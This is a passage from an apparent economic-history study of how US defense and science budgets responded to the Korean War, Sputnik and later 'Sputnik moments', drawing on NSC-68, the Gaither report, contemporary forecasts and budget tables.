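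The report also made an economic argument, which Drew (1994) reprints in full in *NSC-68*. The United States was spending about 6 percent of its national output on the military, or about $15 billion, while the Soviet Union was spending about 14 percent of a much smaller total, or about $9 billion. But the drafters thought the Soviet Union got much more fighting power for each dollar because its soldiers and civilians lived so cheaply. They also thought it had little room to do more, while the United States, they wrote, could in an emergency devote over half of its output to defense, foreign aid and investment, as it had in the Second World War.

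They even suggested that Americans might not have to give up anything. Between 1939 and 1944, the government had increased its annual use of resources by $60 billion to $65 billion at 1939 prices, yet personal consumption had risen by about a fifth. A build-up might again raise total output by more than it cost. But the economy had much less slack in early 1950 than in 1939, so the comparison was too optimistic.

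Some estimates of the threat were also too high. Nitze acknowledged in 1993 that of the 175 Soviet divisions in the CIA's count, only a third had been at full strength, another third had been at half strength, and the rest had been little more than groups of officers. Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable atomic weapons at the end of 1951, when the estimate implied at least 25, and did not begin producing them in quantity until 1953.

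### A program without a price

NSC-68 contained no budget figures. Nitze thought the program would cost about $40 billion a year for four or five years, three times the existing military budget. Acheson told him to leave the number out, so that the government would decide what policy it needed before it argued about how to pay for it.

Johnson regarded the report as a conspiracy between the State Department and the military to break his budget ceiling, and he ordered that all contacts between them go through his office. He signed only after Acheson, the Joint Chiefs and the three service secretaries had signed. Many senior officers were also reluctant. Nitze recalled that they had heard about the ceiling so often that they could not imagine an increase of more than $5 billion. At first they asked for a few more air groups, a couple of divisions and some ships. Poole adds that the Joint Chiefs'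 representatives first made optimistic assumptions about the military balance that would fit the existing budget.

The State Department's two leading experts on the Soviet Union, George Kennan and Charles Bohlen, had a different objection. They believed Soviet leaders cared most about keeping power at home, then about controlling Eastern Europe, and only after that about spreading communism elsewhere. Nitze changed some wording to meet their criticism but never satisfied them.

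Truman was the most important doubter. On April 12, five days after the drafters finished, he asked the NSC to work out which programs the report would require and what they would cost. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC 68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* argues that he was putting off a hard choice. He expected to run again in 1952 and didn't want to raise taxes or cut other spending, as accepting the report would have required, but rejecting it would have let his critics call him soft on communism.

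### The small increases of spring 1950

Even so, pressure for more spending was growing. Business Week reported on April 1 that Truman was starting to weaken on his ceiling, by then $13.5 billion. The administration had just surveyed how much more the economy could produce without causing inflation. Unemployment was now a greater worry than inflation, and the magazine thought this favored the military. Two weeks later, the magazine expected Congress to add $500 million to $1 billion for defense, mainly for aircraft.

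In May Truman allowed at least $350 million more for planes. A request listed in the House Committee on Appropriations' *Supplemental estimate of appropriation and additional contract authorizations* (1950) was for $50 million in appropriations and $300 million in authority to sign contracts. At the end of the month, after a conference with the allies in London, officials were discussing an eventual increase of "a billion or two," most of which they would not spend until 1952. At the same time, according to Ojserkis's *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race*, Truman was asking Johnson to find another half a billion dollars in cuts.

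Ramey's entry for the second quarter of 1950 is $7.7 billion, which represents $2 billion a year in arms for allies over four years. That estimate is generous, because the administration was asking for only $1.2 billion in such aid for the coming year, slightly less than the year before. Business Week expected it to request $2 billion later. Counting the December 1949 ceiling for four years as well would cancel the increase completely. At most, then, expected defense spending rose by a few billion dollars between the Soviet test and June 1950, while Nitze's program would have cost more than $100 billion extra over four years.

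### From $15 billion to $50 billion in three months

North Korean troops crossed the border on June 25, and the United States had committed its own forces by June 30. On July 19 Truman asked Congress for more money. Officials said the programs that followed would both meet the needs of the war and start a longer build-up. The forecasts Ramey collected rose about every two weeks.

| Forecast made in | FY1951 ($bn) | FY1952 ($bn) | FY1953 ($bn) | From about FY1955 ($bn a year) |
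|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1950, before the invasion | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Mid-July | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 | |
| Early August | 33 | 33 | 33 | 27 |
| Late August | 33 | 45 | | 27 |
| Late September | 25.5 | 48 | 50 | 50 |
| December, after China's entry | 26 | 52 | 60 | 55, then 50 |

The figure for FY1951 fell in September because the Pentagon could not spend the money as quickly as first forecast, but expectations for later years nearly doubled that month. In August Johnson had said the country must count on about $25 billion a year for some time, besides aid to allies. By the end of September the Pentagon expected spending to peak at an annual rate of $60 billion in mid-1952 and then level off at about $50 billion.

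Congress quickly added $11.7 billion to the $14 billion already budgeted for the armed forces in FY1951, Time's *Background For War* reported. The total was to buy 5,300 planes, but Senator Lyndon Johnson calculated that price increases during the debate had reduced that number by 750. Congress also approved $5.2 billion more for arming allies, according to a government report on GovInfo. That was over four times what the administration had wanted in June.

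Meanwhile, the NSC's staff was completing the cost study Truman had requested in April. Its September 21 estimate was $35.3 billion for FY1951, rising to $63.4 billion in FY1953. On September 30 Truman adopted NSC-68's conclusions as national policy but sent the cost estimates back for revision. By then he had also replaced Johnson with General George Marshall.

Ramey's entry for the third quarter of 1950 is $179.4 billion, nearly twice her entry for the quarter of Pearl Harbor and about 70 percent of US output in 1949. She averaged the forecasts made during the quarter, as she did for other quarters in 1950 and 1951, and compared the average with the old forecast of $15 billion a year through FY1960.

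### China enters the war

In October, American and allied troops advanced far into North Korea, but a huge Chinese offensive drove them back in late November. Marshall and the Joint Chiefs then moved the deadline for their planned force levels from 1954 to June 1952. Truman asked for another $16.8 billion for the Defense Department, and on December 14 he approved a revised program, NSC-68/4, although it still did not include the cost of the armed forces. He declared a national emergency on December 16.

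Ramey's figure for the fourth quarter is $124 billion, which makes China's entry into the war look about two-thirds as important as the original invasion. Much of that figure comes from averaging. The third-quarter average combines the $27.5 billion forecast of mid-July with the $50 billion forecast of late September, so a large part of September's news appears only in the fourth-quarter figure. Using the last forecast before each event and the last one in each quarter, instead of quarterly averages, gives about $290 billion for the third quarter and $28 billion for the fourth.

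One reason to average is that a single Pentagon forecast from September may not have matched what most people believed. The Wall Street Journal, for instance, wrote in December that people had expected a few weeks earlier to see spending of no more than $45 billion a year. If that lower figure is the starting point, China's entry accounts for about a fifth of the total rise instead of a tenth. By either calculation, most of the increase in expected spending came in the first three months of the war, and China's entry mainly changed how fast the government wanted its new forces.

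### Controls, taxes and the speed of spending

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950. It allowed the president to make companies fill military orders before civilian ones, to allocate scarce materials, to lend money for new factories and to control prices, wages and credit. In January 1951 the government imposed a general freeze on prices and wages.

A December 1950 memorandum by Leon Keyserling, the chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which Drew reprints, explains why officials thought they needed such powers. Keyserling expected spending on security programs to reach an annual rate of about $70 billion in the first half of 1952, a quarter of national output. Military production would take 15 to 20 percent of the country's steel and a little under a third of its copper and aluminum. To free these materials, manufacturers would probably have to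 cut production of cars and other metal consumer goods by at least 60 percent from 1950 levels, and builders would have to cut housing by more than a third.

But Keyserling thought the country could afford much more. Total consumption would stay within 10 percent of its 1950 level and almost a quarter above its 1944 level. He wrote that the program stood about halfway between "business as usual" and a really large use of the economy for defense. Matching the peak effort of the Second World War would have meant spending $130 billion a year.

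Congress also raised income taxes on people and companies in September 1950, added a tax on excess profits in January 1951 and raised rates again that October. The government borrowed far less than it had in the Second World War, running a surplus of about $6 billion in FY1951 and a deficit of less than $2 billion in FY1952. Nitze's later claim that the administration had relied heavily on borrowing is inconsistent with these figures.

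The surplus arose partly because the money was spent slowly. Truman's January 1951 budget (Truman Library, 1951) set total federal spending in FY1952 at $71.6 billion, 78 percent more than in FY1950. In April 1951 he asked for $60.7 billion in military appropriations for FY1952 but estimated that the armed forces would spend only $39.5 billion that year (The American Presidency Project).

The next table compares the defense budgets given in the Wilson Center's *Korea and the Fear of World War III* with outlays from the White House's historical budget tables. The budgets exclude military aid to allies, while the outlays include it.

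| Fiscal year | Defense budget ($bn) | Defense outlays ($bn) | Outlays (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 13 | 14 | 5 |
| 1951 | 48 | 24 | 7 |
| 1952 | 60 | 46 | 13 |
| 1953 | 47 | 53 | 14 |

The budget more than tripled in one year, but outlays did not peak until FY1953, a year after Congress began cutting new appropriations. Defense's share of the economy nearly tripled between FY1950 and FY1953, but it was still well under half its 1944 level.

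Mobilization also slowed as the alarm faded. In March 1951 Business Week wrote that "lethargy is creeping back into mobilization." By June the Pentagon needed 30 months for what it had planned to do in 24. In October Truman approved a plan (published by the Office of the Historian) for steady production through 1953 and 1954 instead of a sharp peak. Its drafters reasoned that the country could not know when an attack might come, so it needed forces it could maintain for years.

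### Why the end of the fighting mattered so little

On September 30, 1950, when American and South Korean forces were winning, Business Week reported that the Pentagon's spending forecasts would stay about the same even if the war ended soon. The NSC's cost study had concluded nine days earlier that the end of the Korean operation would not "appreciably affect" its estimates. The December program even assumed that the fighting would be over by the middle of 1951.

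Most of the money was for forces that could defend Western Europe, protect North America and strike the Soviet Union from the air. The build-up sent four more divisions to Europe and paid for the development of long-range bombers such as the B-52. It increased the armed forces from 1.5 million to 3.3 million people.

Business Week estimated in June 1953 that the fighting in Korea was costing about $5 billion a year, roughly a tenth of all defense spending. Because the troops would have to stay after a truce, the magazine expected the cost to fall only to $4 billion in the first year and $3 billion in the second.

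After the fighting stopped in July 1953, outlays fell, as planners had long intended, but they settled at about $43 billion in both FY1955 and FY1956, three times the FY1950 level. That was about 10 percent of GDP, twice the share before the war. The tendency of spending to stay above its old level after a crisis is called the ratchet effect, but here officials had planned from the first months of the war for most of the new spending to outlast it.

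The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1953, and the budget again hardly responded. Business Week wrote in October that the test had ended the hope of getting "more arms for less money," and expected about $1 billion extra for air defense in FY1955. By late December the Pentagon's forecast for FY1955 had fallen by about $2 billion. Ramey judged that the talk of cuts and increases canceled out, and recorded no shock.

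### Why the invasion moved money when the bomb had not

The simplest explanation for the build-up is fear of a third world war. Truman wrote in his diary on December 9, 1950, "It looks like World War III is here." A week earlier, the CIA had warned him that Moscow might be trying to start a general war between the United States and China. In January 1951, Stuart Symington, the head of the National Security Resources Board, told Truman that nobody could still doubt that the Soviets would attack when they were ready. The Wilson Center concludes that this fear drove the build-up.

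The timing counts against a strong version of this view. The panic came in December, but the forecasts had already risen most of the way to their peak by the end of September. When the panic passed in the spring, the forecasts barely fell. Fear of an immediate world war explains why the planners moved their target from 1954 to 1952, and probably why they raised the peak from $50 billion to $60 billion.

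A less extreme fear fits the summer of 1950 better. Nearly all American officials believed that Moscow was behind the invasion, and Poole stresses how shaken they were that the Soviet Union would support open aggression in a place that mattered little to its own security. A country willing to do that in Korea might also do it in Germany. Ojserkis argues that the Soviet threat in Central Europe, far more than the war in Korea, led Truman to rearm, and that he made the main decisions between June 25 and September 19. The best single explanation for why the invasion moved the budget and the bomb did not is that the invasion seemed to show what the Soviet Union was willing to do now, while the bomb had shown what it would be able to do in a few years.

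The bomb may still have contributed to the American build-up indirectly, by helping to cause North Korea's invasion of the South. Stalin approved the invasion in advance, and Burr writes that having the bomb emboldened him to do so. But Stalin had other reasons for confidence that spring, including the communist victory in China, so it is hard to say how much the bomb mattered.

Domestic politics explains less. Truman's opponents were already accusing his administration of weakness toward communism, and he had good reason not to look passive after June 25. But the same accusations had been loud all spring, and together with worries about unemployment they had produced an increase of only about $1 billion. Not all his opponents wanted more arms, either. Senator Robert Taft's wing of the Republican Party opposed long commitments abroad, and in December 1950 former president Herbert Hoover called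 for a retreat to the defense of the Western Hemisphere. The invasion did let Truman ask for tax increases that had looked politically dangerous to him in April.

Some historians have pointed instead to Europe's shortage of dollars. The Marshall Plan, the American program to rebuild European economies, was due to end in mid-1952, but Europeans would still need dollars to buy American goods. Military aid could keep supplying them after Congress had tired of economic aid. Officials certainly thought about this. Business Week reported in March 1950 that they were beginning to prepare Congress for aid after 1952, and in May that they had promised at least $1 billion a year.

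Foreign aid was too small a share of the build-up for Europe's economic needs to be the main cause. In the January 1951 budget, all foreign aid came to $7.5 billion of the $52.5 billion planned for security in FY1952. About three-quarters of the aid in the December program would be weapons made in American factories, which did little to supply Europe with dollars. Europe's economic needs help explain why the build-up included aid, but they can't explain why the budget for American forces more than tripled.

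The last explanation is that NSC-68, a plan for higher defense spending, was ready before the Korean War but lacked support. Drew writes that many officials opposed its likely cost until the invasion of South Korea made its view of the Soviet Union seem more realistic. Truman then adopted its conclusions almost unchanged, and spending settled close to the $40 billion a year that Nitze privately had in mind.

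In June 1950, NSC-68 was much less of a plan than the Victory Program had been in 1941. It listed no divisions, ships or aircraft to buy. The NSC finished the first cost study only on September 21, almost seven weeks after forecasts had reached $33 billion. The services had only modest plans ready, which Nitze recalled came to $5 billion at most. The first increases were therefore largely improvised. NSC-68 had more effect on how long the spending lasted, because it gave officials a reason to keep large forces after the fighting stopped. Without it, they might have treated Korea as a local war and cut the budget afterward.

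Truman gave conflicting accounts of what would have happened without the invasion of South Korea. In July 1951 he told Congress that the country would have increased its defenses anyway, though by less. In January 1953 he told a reporter that without Stalin's mistake in Korea, "we'd have done what we did after World War I: completely disarmed." Both statements served a purpose, and neither fits the evidence from the spring of 1950 well. The administration was moving slowly toward an extra $1 billion or $2 billion a year for defense. Without Korea or some similar attack, the defense budget a few years later would probably have been $16 billion or $17 billion, well under half of what NSC-68 required.

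## What did Sputnik change, and what did it leave alone?

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union put Sputnik, a 184-pound metal ball 22 inches across, into orbit. It carried a radio transmitter whose beeps listeners could pick up on the ground. Six weeks later President Eisenhower gave up the $38 billion ceiling on military spending that his officials had still been defending in October, but he sought an increase of only $1 billion to $2 billion for the next fiscal year. Some of the best-known changes attributed to Sputnik had begun before the launch, and the largest, the moon program, came from a separate decision in 1961.

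### Why a satellite looked like a weapon

The satellite was harmless, but people feared the rocket that launched it, because a rocket that can push a satellite to 18,000 miles an hour can also carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Soviet missile program records that Moscow had announced a successful test of such a weapon, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), in August. After the satellite launch, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the New York Times that some American statesmen had not believed the announcement, and that only "technically ignorant people" could still doubt it.

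The Soviet Union launched a second satellite on November 3. It weighed 1,121 pounds and carried a dog. A rocket able to lift it could send a missile 5,000 miles. NASA's history of the period quotes Senator Richard Russell, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, as saying the Russians beyond doubt had "the ultimate weapon."

Russell went too far, because a usable missile also needs a warhead light enough to carry and a guidance system that can bring it down near its target. *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter of the 2024 book *Eisenhower for Our Time*, explains that the Soviet Union had neither yet. Soviet rockets were so powerful partly because Soviet engineers could not make small instruments or light alloys, and so had heavier loads to lift. American officials did not know this in October 1957.

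The administration knew that the launch was coming. Minutes of the National Security Council (1957) for October 10 show Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, reporting that his analysts had expected the Soviets to be able to launch a satellite from November. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, admitted that Soviet rocketry was nonetheless better than the government had thought. Two days earlier, he had told Eisenhower that the US Army could have orbited a satellite a year or more earlier. One of the Army's rockets had climbed 682 miles in September 1956, higher than Sputnik ever went. But the administration had given the satellite project to a separate Navy team with a new rocket, Vanguard, to avoid slowing down the missile programs and to let scientists everywhere share the data.

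Eisenhower also had evidence he would not make public. Since 1956, American U-2 spy planes had been crossing the Soviet Union at 70,000 feet and photographing strips of territory 125 miles wide and 3,000 miles long. According to *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, the pictures showed him that the Soviets were still in the early stages of testing ICBMs and had made no preparations to deploy them. Dulles advised him to reveal that the United States could take such photographs, but Eisenhower refused because he did not want to endanger the flights.

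### How worried was the public?

Polls from the time show much less alarm among ordinary Americans than in Washington. *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), from the International Affairs Seminars of Washington, includes a review of them by the social psychologist Donald Michael. The Opinion Research Corporation found that 13 percent of Americans thought the country had fallen dangerously behind the Soviet Union. Another 36 percent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 percent thought it was at least level. In a Gallup sample from Washington and Chicago, half thought Sputnik had damaged American prestige, but 60 percent expected the United States to make the next great advance.

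In Baltimore, 60 percent of people had heard of earth satellites, but only about 17 percent had a realistic idea of what they were, and weeks of newspaper coverage barely changed these figures. Michael concluded that if Sputnik had traumatized anyone, it was people in Washington, who took the amount of news coverage as a measure of public concern.

Other polls look more worrying. American Heritage reports that Gallup soon found that half of Americans believed the Soviets led in missiles and long-range rockets. The two sets of results are compatible, since a person can think a rival is ahead in rocketry and still expect to catch up. Eisenhower's approval rating fell from 79 percent in January 1957 to 57 percent in November, but a survey by the pollster Claude Robinson suggested that the drop came in the summer and that Sputnik did not deepen it. In that survey, 39 percent blamed Eisenhower's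 leadership for the country's lag in missiles, while 69 percent blamed science education.

The damage abroad was probably greater. The U.S. Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) concluded within two weeks that American prestige had suffered a severe blow and that allies were worried about the military balance.

### From $38 billion to $39.4 billion

Eisenhower defended the ceiling because he thought repeated deficits would weaken the economy that defense depended on. In October, contractors were still dealing with canceled orders and delayed deliveries caused by the summer's effort to get back under it. The table combines the Business Week reports that Ramey collected with the administration's private figures.

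| Date in 1957 | Position | FY1958 ($bn) | FY1959 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Business Week: ceiling still in force | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| November 2 | Business Week: limits relaxed, but a sharp rise unlikely | above 38 | |
| November 11 | Eisenhower, in private | | 39.0–39.5 |
| November 16 | Business Week: Eisenhower commits to a rise | 38.6 | 40–41 |
| November 23 | Business Week | | 39–40 |
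| December 5 | Defense secretary, in private | 38.6 | 39.4 |

In mid-October officials were arguing that more money would not speed up the missile program, which already cost at least $1.5 billion a year. The first change came around the end of the month, before the second Sputnik, when Neil McElroy, the new secretary of defense, loosened the spending limits. On November 11 Eisenhower told McElroy that a $38 billion budget was not "sacrosanct", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957). But he wanted to keep it below $40 billion, and he expected the Pentagon to save at least $600 million on things like executive aircraft.

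Three days later the armed services explained what the ceiling would mean. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 345th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records that the Army would shrink from 18 divisions to 14 by June 1959. Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's nuclear bomber force, would lose 7 of its 50 wings. The officials then listed programs they wanted to exempt from the ceiling, which came to about $4.8 billion in new spending authority. Eisenhower remarked that the Joint Chiefs had called $38 billion a sufficient minimum only two and a half years earlier.

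By December 5 McElroy had reduced the list. He proposed asking Congress for an extra $1.26 billion in authority for the year in progress, to disperse SAC's bombers, detect incoming missiles, buy more missiles and speed up Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. Another *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records Eisenhower's view that about two-thirds of this money, or roughly $840 million, would serve "more to stabilize public opinion than to meet the real need." McElroy agreed, and added that there was "no panic in that kind of a program."

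The increase also barely changed the planned cuts in manpower. The services had about 2.8 million people in June 1957. The $38 billion plan would have reduced that to 2.5 million, and in December McElroy told the services to plan for 2.525 million. The new money went to missiles, bombers and pay, and part of the pay increase had been proposed before Sputnik.

Congress then added to the program. McElroy had proposed $38.8 billion in new authority for FY1959, but a later State Department memorandum gives the final figure as $41.8 billion. Actual spending rose to about $41 billion in FY1959 and $41.2 billion in FY1960, then to about $43.2 billion in FY1961, after a failed summit with the Soviets and John F. Kennedy's first additions as president. Business Week's forecasts of late 1957, on which Ramey based her $10.3 billion estimate, were therefore nearly right.

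The economy grew faster than the military budget, so military spending fell from about 10 percent of GDP in the mid-1950s to about 9 percent in 1960.

### The Gaither report

Eisenhower received a far more expensive proposal during this argument. In the spring of 1957 he had appointed a panel, led by the lawyer Rowan Gaither, to study a $40 billion plan for shelters against nuclear attack. The panel expanded its study to the whole strategic balance. More than ninety people took part, and they delivered their conclusions on November 7, four days after the second Sputnik.

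The Security Resources Panel, as the group was formally called, estimated in its *Report to the President* (1957) that Soviet output was only a little over a third of American output but was growing 50 percent faster. The Soviet Union put so much of its output into arms and heavy industry that its combined spending on them already matched that of the United States. If Soviet military spending kept rising at the pace of the 1950s and American military spending stayed flat, the Soviets might be spending twice as much as the Americans within a decade.

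The panel's most urgent worry was SAC. Most of its bombers stood on a limited number of bases and would need too long to take off after a warning. The panel thought Soviet bombers could already exploit this weakness in a surprise attack, and Soviet ICBMs might do so by late 1959. It recommended that up to 500 bombers be ready to leave within the available warning time, that the Air Force spread them over more airfields, and that the first force of American ICBMs grow from 80 to 600. It gave lower priority to a national system of fallout shelters.

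The panel's highest-priority measures would have cost an extra $3 billion to $5 billion a year for five years. In total, the panel wanted spending of around $44 billion a year for 1960 and 1961, $6 billion above the old ceiling, and Business Week reported that it wanted only slightly less for the decade after that. Actual spending in FY1960 was $3.2 billion above the ceiling, a little over half the increase the panel wanted, and some of that increase paid for higher wages and prices instead of the panel's program.

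Eisenhower accepted part of the panel's advice, above all on protecting SAC, but he did not build the shelters. He asked whether the panel wanted to put controls on the economy, and remarked that a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt its recommendations in full, whatever the effect on the people. The historian David Snead has criticized the panel for never assessing how likely the Soviets were to risk an attack. That is a serious omission because the panel justified its program by the danger of a surprise attack.

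Unlike the drafters of NSC-68, the Gaither panel estimated the cost of its proposals, and it delivered them at the height of the Sputnik scare. In December, the Washington Post published a summary in a story that described the country as in "the gravest danger in its history." Even so, the panel could not get its whole program adopted over the objections of President Eisenhower, who doubted the threat.

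### New agencies and science funding

Sputnik had a larger effect on how the government organized and paid for science. The table lists the main results alongside what already existed in October 1957.

| Result | Date | Money | Before Sputnik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science adviser and White House science committee | November 1957 | No large programs of their own | The committee existed in a lesser office |
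| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | February 1958 | Took over military space work, for which officials had discussed about $200 million | Each service ran its own projects |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | FY1959 | Up from about $40 million to about $134 million | Existed since 1950 |
| National Defense Education Act | September 1958 | $1.6 billion over four years, as proposed | Officials were already planning it |
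| National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) | July 1958 | About $400 million in FY1960 | An aeronautics committee had existed since 1915 |

The first change was the post of science adviser, which the physicist Isidor Rabi suggested to Eisenhower in mid-October. Eisenhower gave it to James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Wang (2015), in *Sputnik Moments*, describes the appointment as a choice between two interpretations of the launch. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, called the launch a defeat worse than Pearl Harbor and wanted many more nuclear weapons. Killian and his colleagues saw it as a reason to improve science and education, and several of them later helped Eisenhower pursue a ban on nuclear tests.

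ARPA was a response to rivalry within the Pentagon as much as to the Soviet Union. The Army, Navy and Air Force had competing missile and satellite projects, and Eisenhower had complained about the duplication. Defense Secretary Neil McElroy put all military space work under the new agency in February 1958, while senators were proposing to put the space program under the Atomic Energy Commission or a new department of science. Later that year Congress also gave the defense secretary more power over the services.

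NASA took longer because Eisenhower did not at first want a civilian space agency. He expected reconnaissance satellites to be the main use of space for some years, and wanted the Defense Department to run everything. Killian and the science committee persuaded him that military control would restrict research and make cooperation with other countries harder. They proposed enlarging the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics. Eisenhower sent the NASA bill to Congress on April 2, 1958, and signed it on July 29.

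The education act is the best example of a ready plan in the Sputnik case. For two years, Eisenhower had asked Congress to help build classrooms, but disputes over racial segregation had held up the bills. Marion Folsom, the secretary of health, education and welfare, later recalled that he and the president had decided before the launch to focus on mathematics and science teaching instead. Sputnik was in orbit by the time Folsom presented the plan to the cabinet. Eisenhower proposed the program in January 1958. The House replaced his proposed 10,000 scholarships a year with loans, and the act passed with little other trouble. The idea predated Sputnik, but the launch probably explains why this bill passed so easily after the earlier ones had failed.

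The education act, NASA and the extra money for the NSF came to at most about $900 million a year around 1960, according to the table's figures. Sputnik's effect on spending was smaller, because NASA inherited staff and projects that the government was already paying for. Adding this civilian money to Ramey's figure would noticeably raise the estimated cost of the American response, but it would still be far below the cost of the Korean build-up.

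Some of the effects on science lasted much longer. American Heritage reports that spending on basic research rose from 0.12 percent of national output in 1953 to 0.38 percent in 1968. That period began four years before Sputnik and included the moon program, so the launch can explain only part of the increase. Wang argues that Sputnik also gave scientists national prestige as a new reason to ask for money, and that they used it successfully to get a $100 million particle accelerator at Stanford.

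### The recession as a rival cause

The American economy was already weakening when Sputnik went up. Stock prices had begun to falter in the summer, according to The Globalist's *The Sputnik Shock* (2007). At the November 14 council meeting, officials lowered their forecast of federal revenue for the year from $76 billion to $72–73 billion. Raymond Saulnier, the president's chief economist, told the meeting that either a tax cut or more government spending could reverse the slump. In December, Eisenhower hoped that greater confidence in the country's security might spread to the economy.

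In January 1958 Eisenhower proposed $73.9 billion in total spending, and by midsummer the figure was over $79 billion. Business Week attributed the rise to both Sputnik and the recession. Defense spending in FY1959 was only about $1.6 billion above McElroy's December plan, so defense accounts for at most about a third of the $5 billion increase. Even that third may not all be due to Sputnik, since a congressman who wanted to help the unemployed in his district had a reason to vote for missiles as well as highways.

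The recession also rules out a lack of spare capacity as the explanation for the small military response. The country had idle workers and factories in 1958 that could have supported a larger build-up, but Eisenhower chose not to use them.

### The missile gap

After Sputnik, many politicians and journalists came to believe that the Soviet Union had, or soon would have, far more long-range missiles than the United States. The idea of a "missile gap" had several origins. Senator Stuart Symington spoke of "growing Communist superiority" in missiles within days of the launch. The Gaither panel assumed the Soviets had probably moved ahead in developing ICBMs. A speaker at a 1976 congressional hearing said the panel's report had "invented the first missile gap." Khrushchev's boasts encouraged the belief, and Kennedy made the gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

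*Sputnik and the Race for Space* presents Eisenhower as a man who knew the truth and could not tell it, which is mostly fair but overstates his certainty. Photographs covered only narrow strips of the Soviet Union, so they could show that there were no missiles under the flight path but could not rule them out elsewhere. The Gaither panel also relied on the government's own intelligence estimates, and some of its members had seen particularly sensitive material. Eisenhower was probably being honest when he told reporters in October 1957 that he wished the United States were "further ahead and knew more" about missiles.

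Satellites gave the United States better evidence because they could cover far more ground than planes. The U-2 flights over Soviet territory ended in May 1960, when the Soviets shot one down, and an American reconnaissance satellite returned its first photographs that August. By September 1961 American intelligence credited the Soviet Union with only 10 to 25 ICBM launchers, fewer than the United States had, so the missile gap was in America's favor. The next month Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said publicly that American nuclear forces were stronger than the Soviet Union's.

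It is hard to say how much the mistaken belief in a missile gap added to defense spending. By July 1961 Kennedy had raised planned defense spending to $46.6 billion, $5.4 billion more than Eisenhower had spent in FY1960. But much of the increase was for conventional forces and the Berlin crisis, which Kennedy would have wanted to fund even if no one had believed in a missile gap.

### Was Eisenhower complacent?

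Government spending on missiles rose from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957, which is evidence against the critics who said in 1957 that Eisenhower had let the Soviets get ahead to save money. Symington blamed cuts made "for fiscal reasons," and newspapers portrayed a president who did not understand what had happened. Wernher von Braun, the Army's leading rocket engineer, had begged McElroy on the night of the launch to let him put up a satellite, but he traced the country's problem to the years from 1945 to 1951, when it had hardly any ballistic missile program.

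The critics had a better case on the satellite itself. Eisenhower gave the project a low priority even though he knew that being first would bring what he called a great psychological advantage. He later conceded that using the Army's rocket from the start would have been easier. After Sputnik's launch he promised a satellite for December, but the Vanguard rocket exploded on its launchpad on December 6 in front of the press. The Army put a satellite into orbit on February 1, 1958, less than three months after receiving its orders.

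Most historians now think Eisenhower was right to resist larger spending increases. Robert Divine wrote in *The Sputnik Challenge* that events had "fully justified" his restraint, but that he failed as a leader because he could not convince Americans they were safe. Yanek Mieczkowski replies that most Americans never panicked, and that politicians, journalists, defense companies and scientists seeking grants created the crisis. If Mieczkowski is right, and the polls largely support him, Divine's criticism needs revising, because Eisenhower lost the confidence of Congress and the press more than that of the public.

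Eisenhower paid for the cheaper measures that would matter most if the pessimists were right, such as getting bombers off the ground faster, but put off buying large numbers of liquid-fueled missiles that better ones would soon replace. He also approved some spending he considered militarily unnecessary in order to reassure the public. The main drawback of his approach was its secrecy, which let his critics keep claiming a missile gap that he had good reason to doubt.

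### The moon program was a second decision

Eisenhower rejected the idea of answering Sputnik with a trip to the moon, though people often treat the moon landings as the American response. At the council meeting six days after the launch, Arthur Larson, the head of the U.S. Information Agency, suggested trying to be first at something bigger, such as putting a man in orbit or reaching the moon. Eisenhower replied that the country could not try to outdo the Russians in every field of science. When a Republican senator argued for sending a probe to the moon in February 1958, the president said he would "rather have a good Redstone," the Army's missile, and added, "I don't think we have an enemy on the moon!"

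Eisenhower left office in January 1961 without approving a moon landing. Kennedy was not eager at first either. In March he gave NASA more money for large rockets but put off its request to develop Apollo, the spacecraft that would carry astronauts to the moon.

Two events in April changed Kennedy's mind. On April 12 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the earth. On April 17 about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. Gagarin's flight was another Soviet triumph in space after Sputnik, and the failed invasion made the new president look weak. On April 20 Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson to find a space program in which the United States could beat the Soviets. The two events came so close together that nobody can say with confidence whether Gagarin's flight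 alone would have been enough, but it does at least explain why Kennedy looked for a victory in space.

On May 25 Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the moon before the end of the decade. The New York Times estimated the cost at $20 billion to $40 billion. By July a ten-year, $35 billion space program was moving through Congress "swiftly and almost casually," Business Week wrote, and almost nobody was asking about the money. In 1957, by contrast, Eisenhower and his officials had argued for weeks over increases of a few hundred million dollars.

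Ramey's entry for the quarter of Kennedy's speech is $31.1 billion, of which $29.9 billion is for the moon program. That total is three times her entry for Sputnik, but it covers ten years of spending instead of four. Over four years the moon program would come to about $13 billion, so the two responses were closer in size than the two entries are.

Defense spending rose by a few percent after Sputnik, while NASA's spending grew almost fifteenfold between FY1960 and 1966. In 1966 it reached $5.9 billion, or 4.4 percent of the federal budget, according to Distillations' *Sputnik Fever* (2014). This was more than the government spent on transportation, welfare or education. Because of Sputnik, Kennedy had an agency that could run a moon program, and both governments saw space flight as a contest, but Sputnik had not convinced any decision-maker that going to the moon was worth $35 billion.

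## Why did most later "Sputnik moments" bring little new money?

Politicians and commentators have declared many new Sputnik moments, events that reveal a rival's technical lead and that people expect to spur a national response. Most of these alarms were about trade or prestige, and little new money followed, even compared with the modest rise in military spending after 1957. The alarm over a Chinese missile test in 2021 was military, but the test added little to a danger the United States already faced. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led to far more new spending, though it was not mainly a technological surprise.

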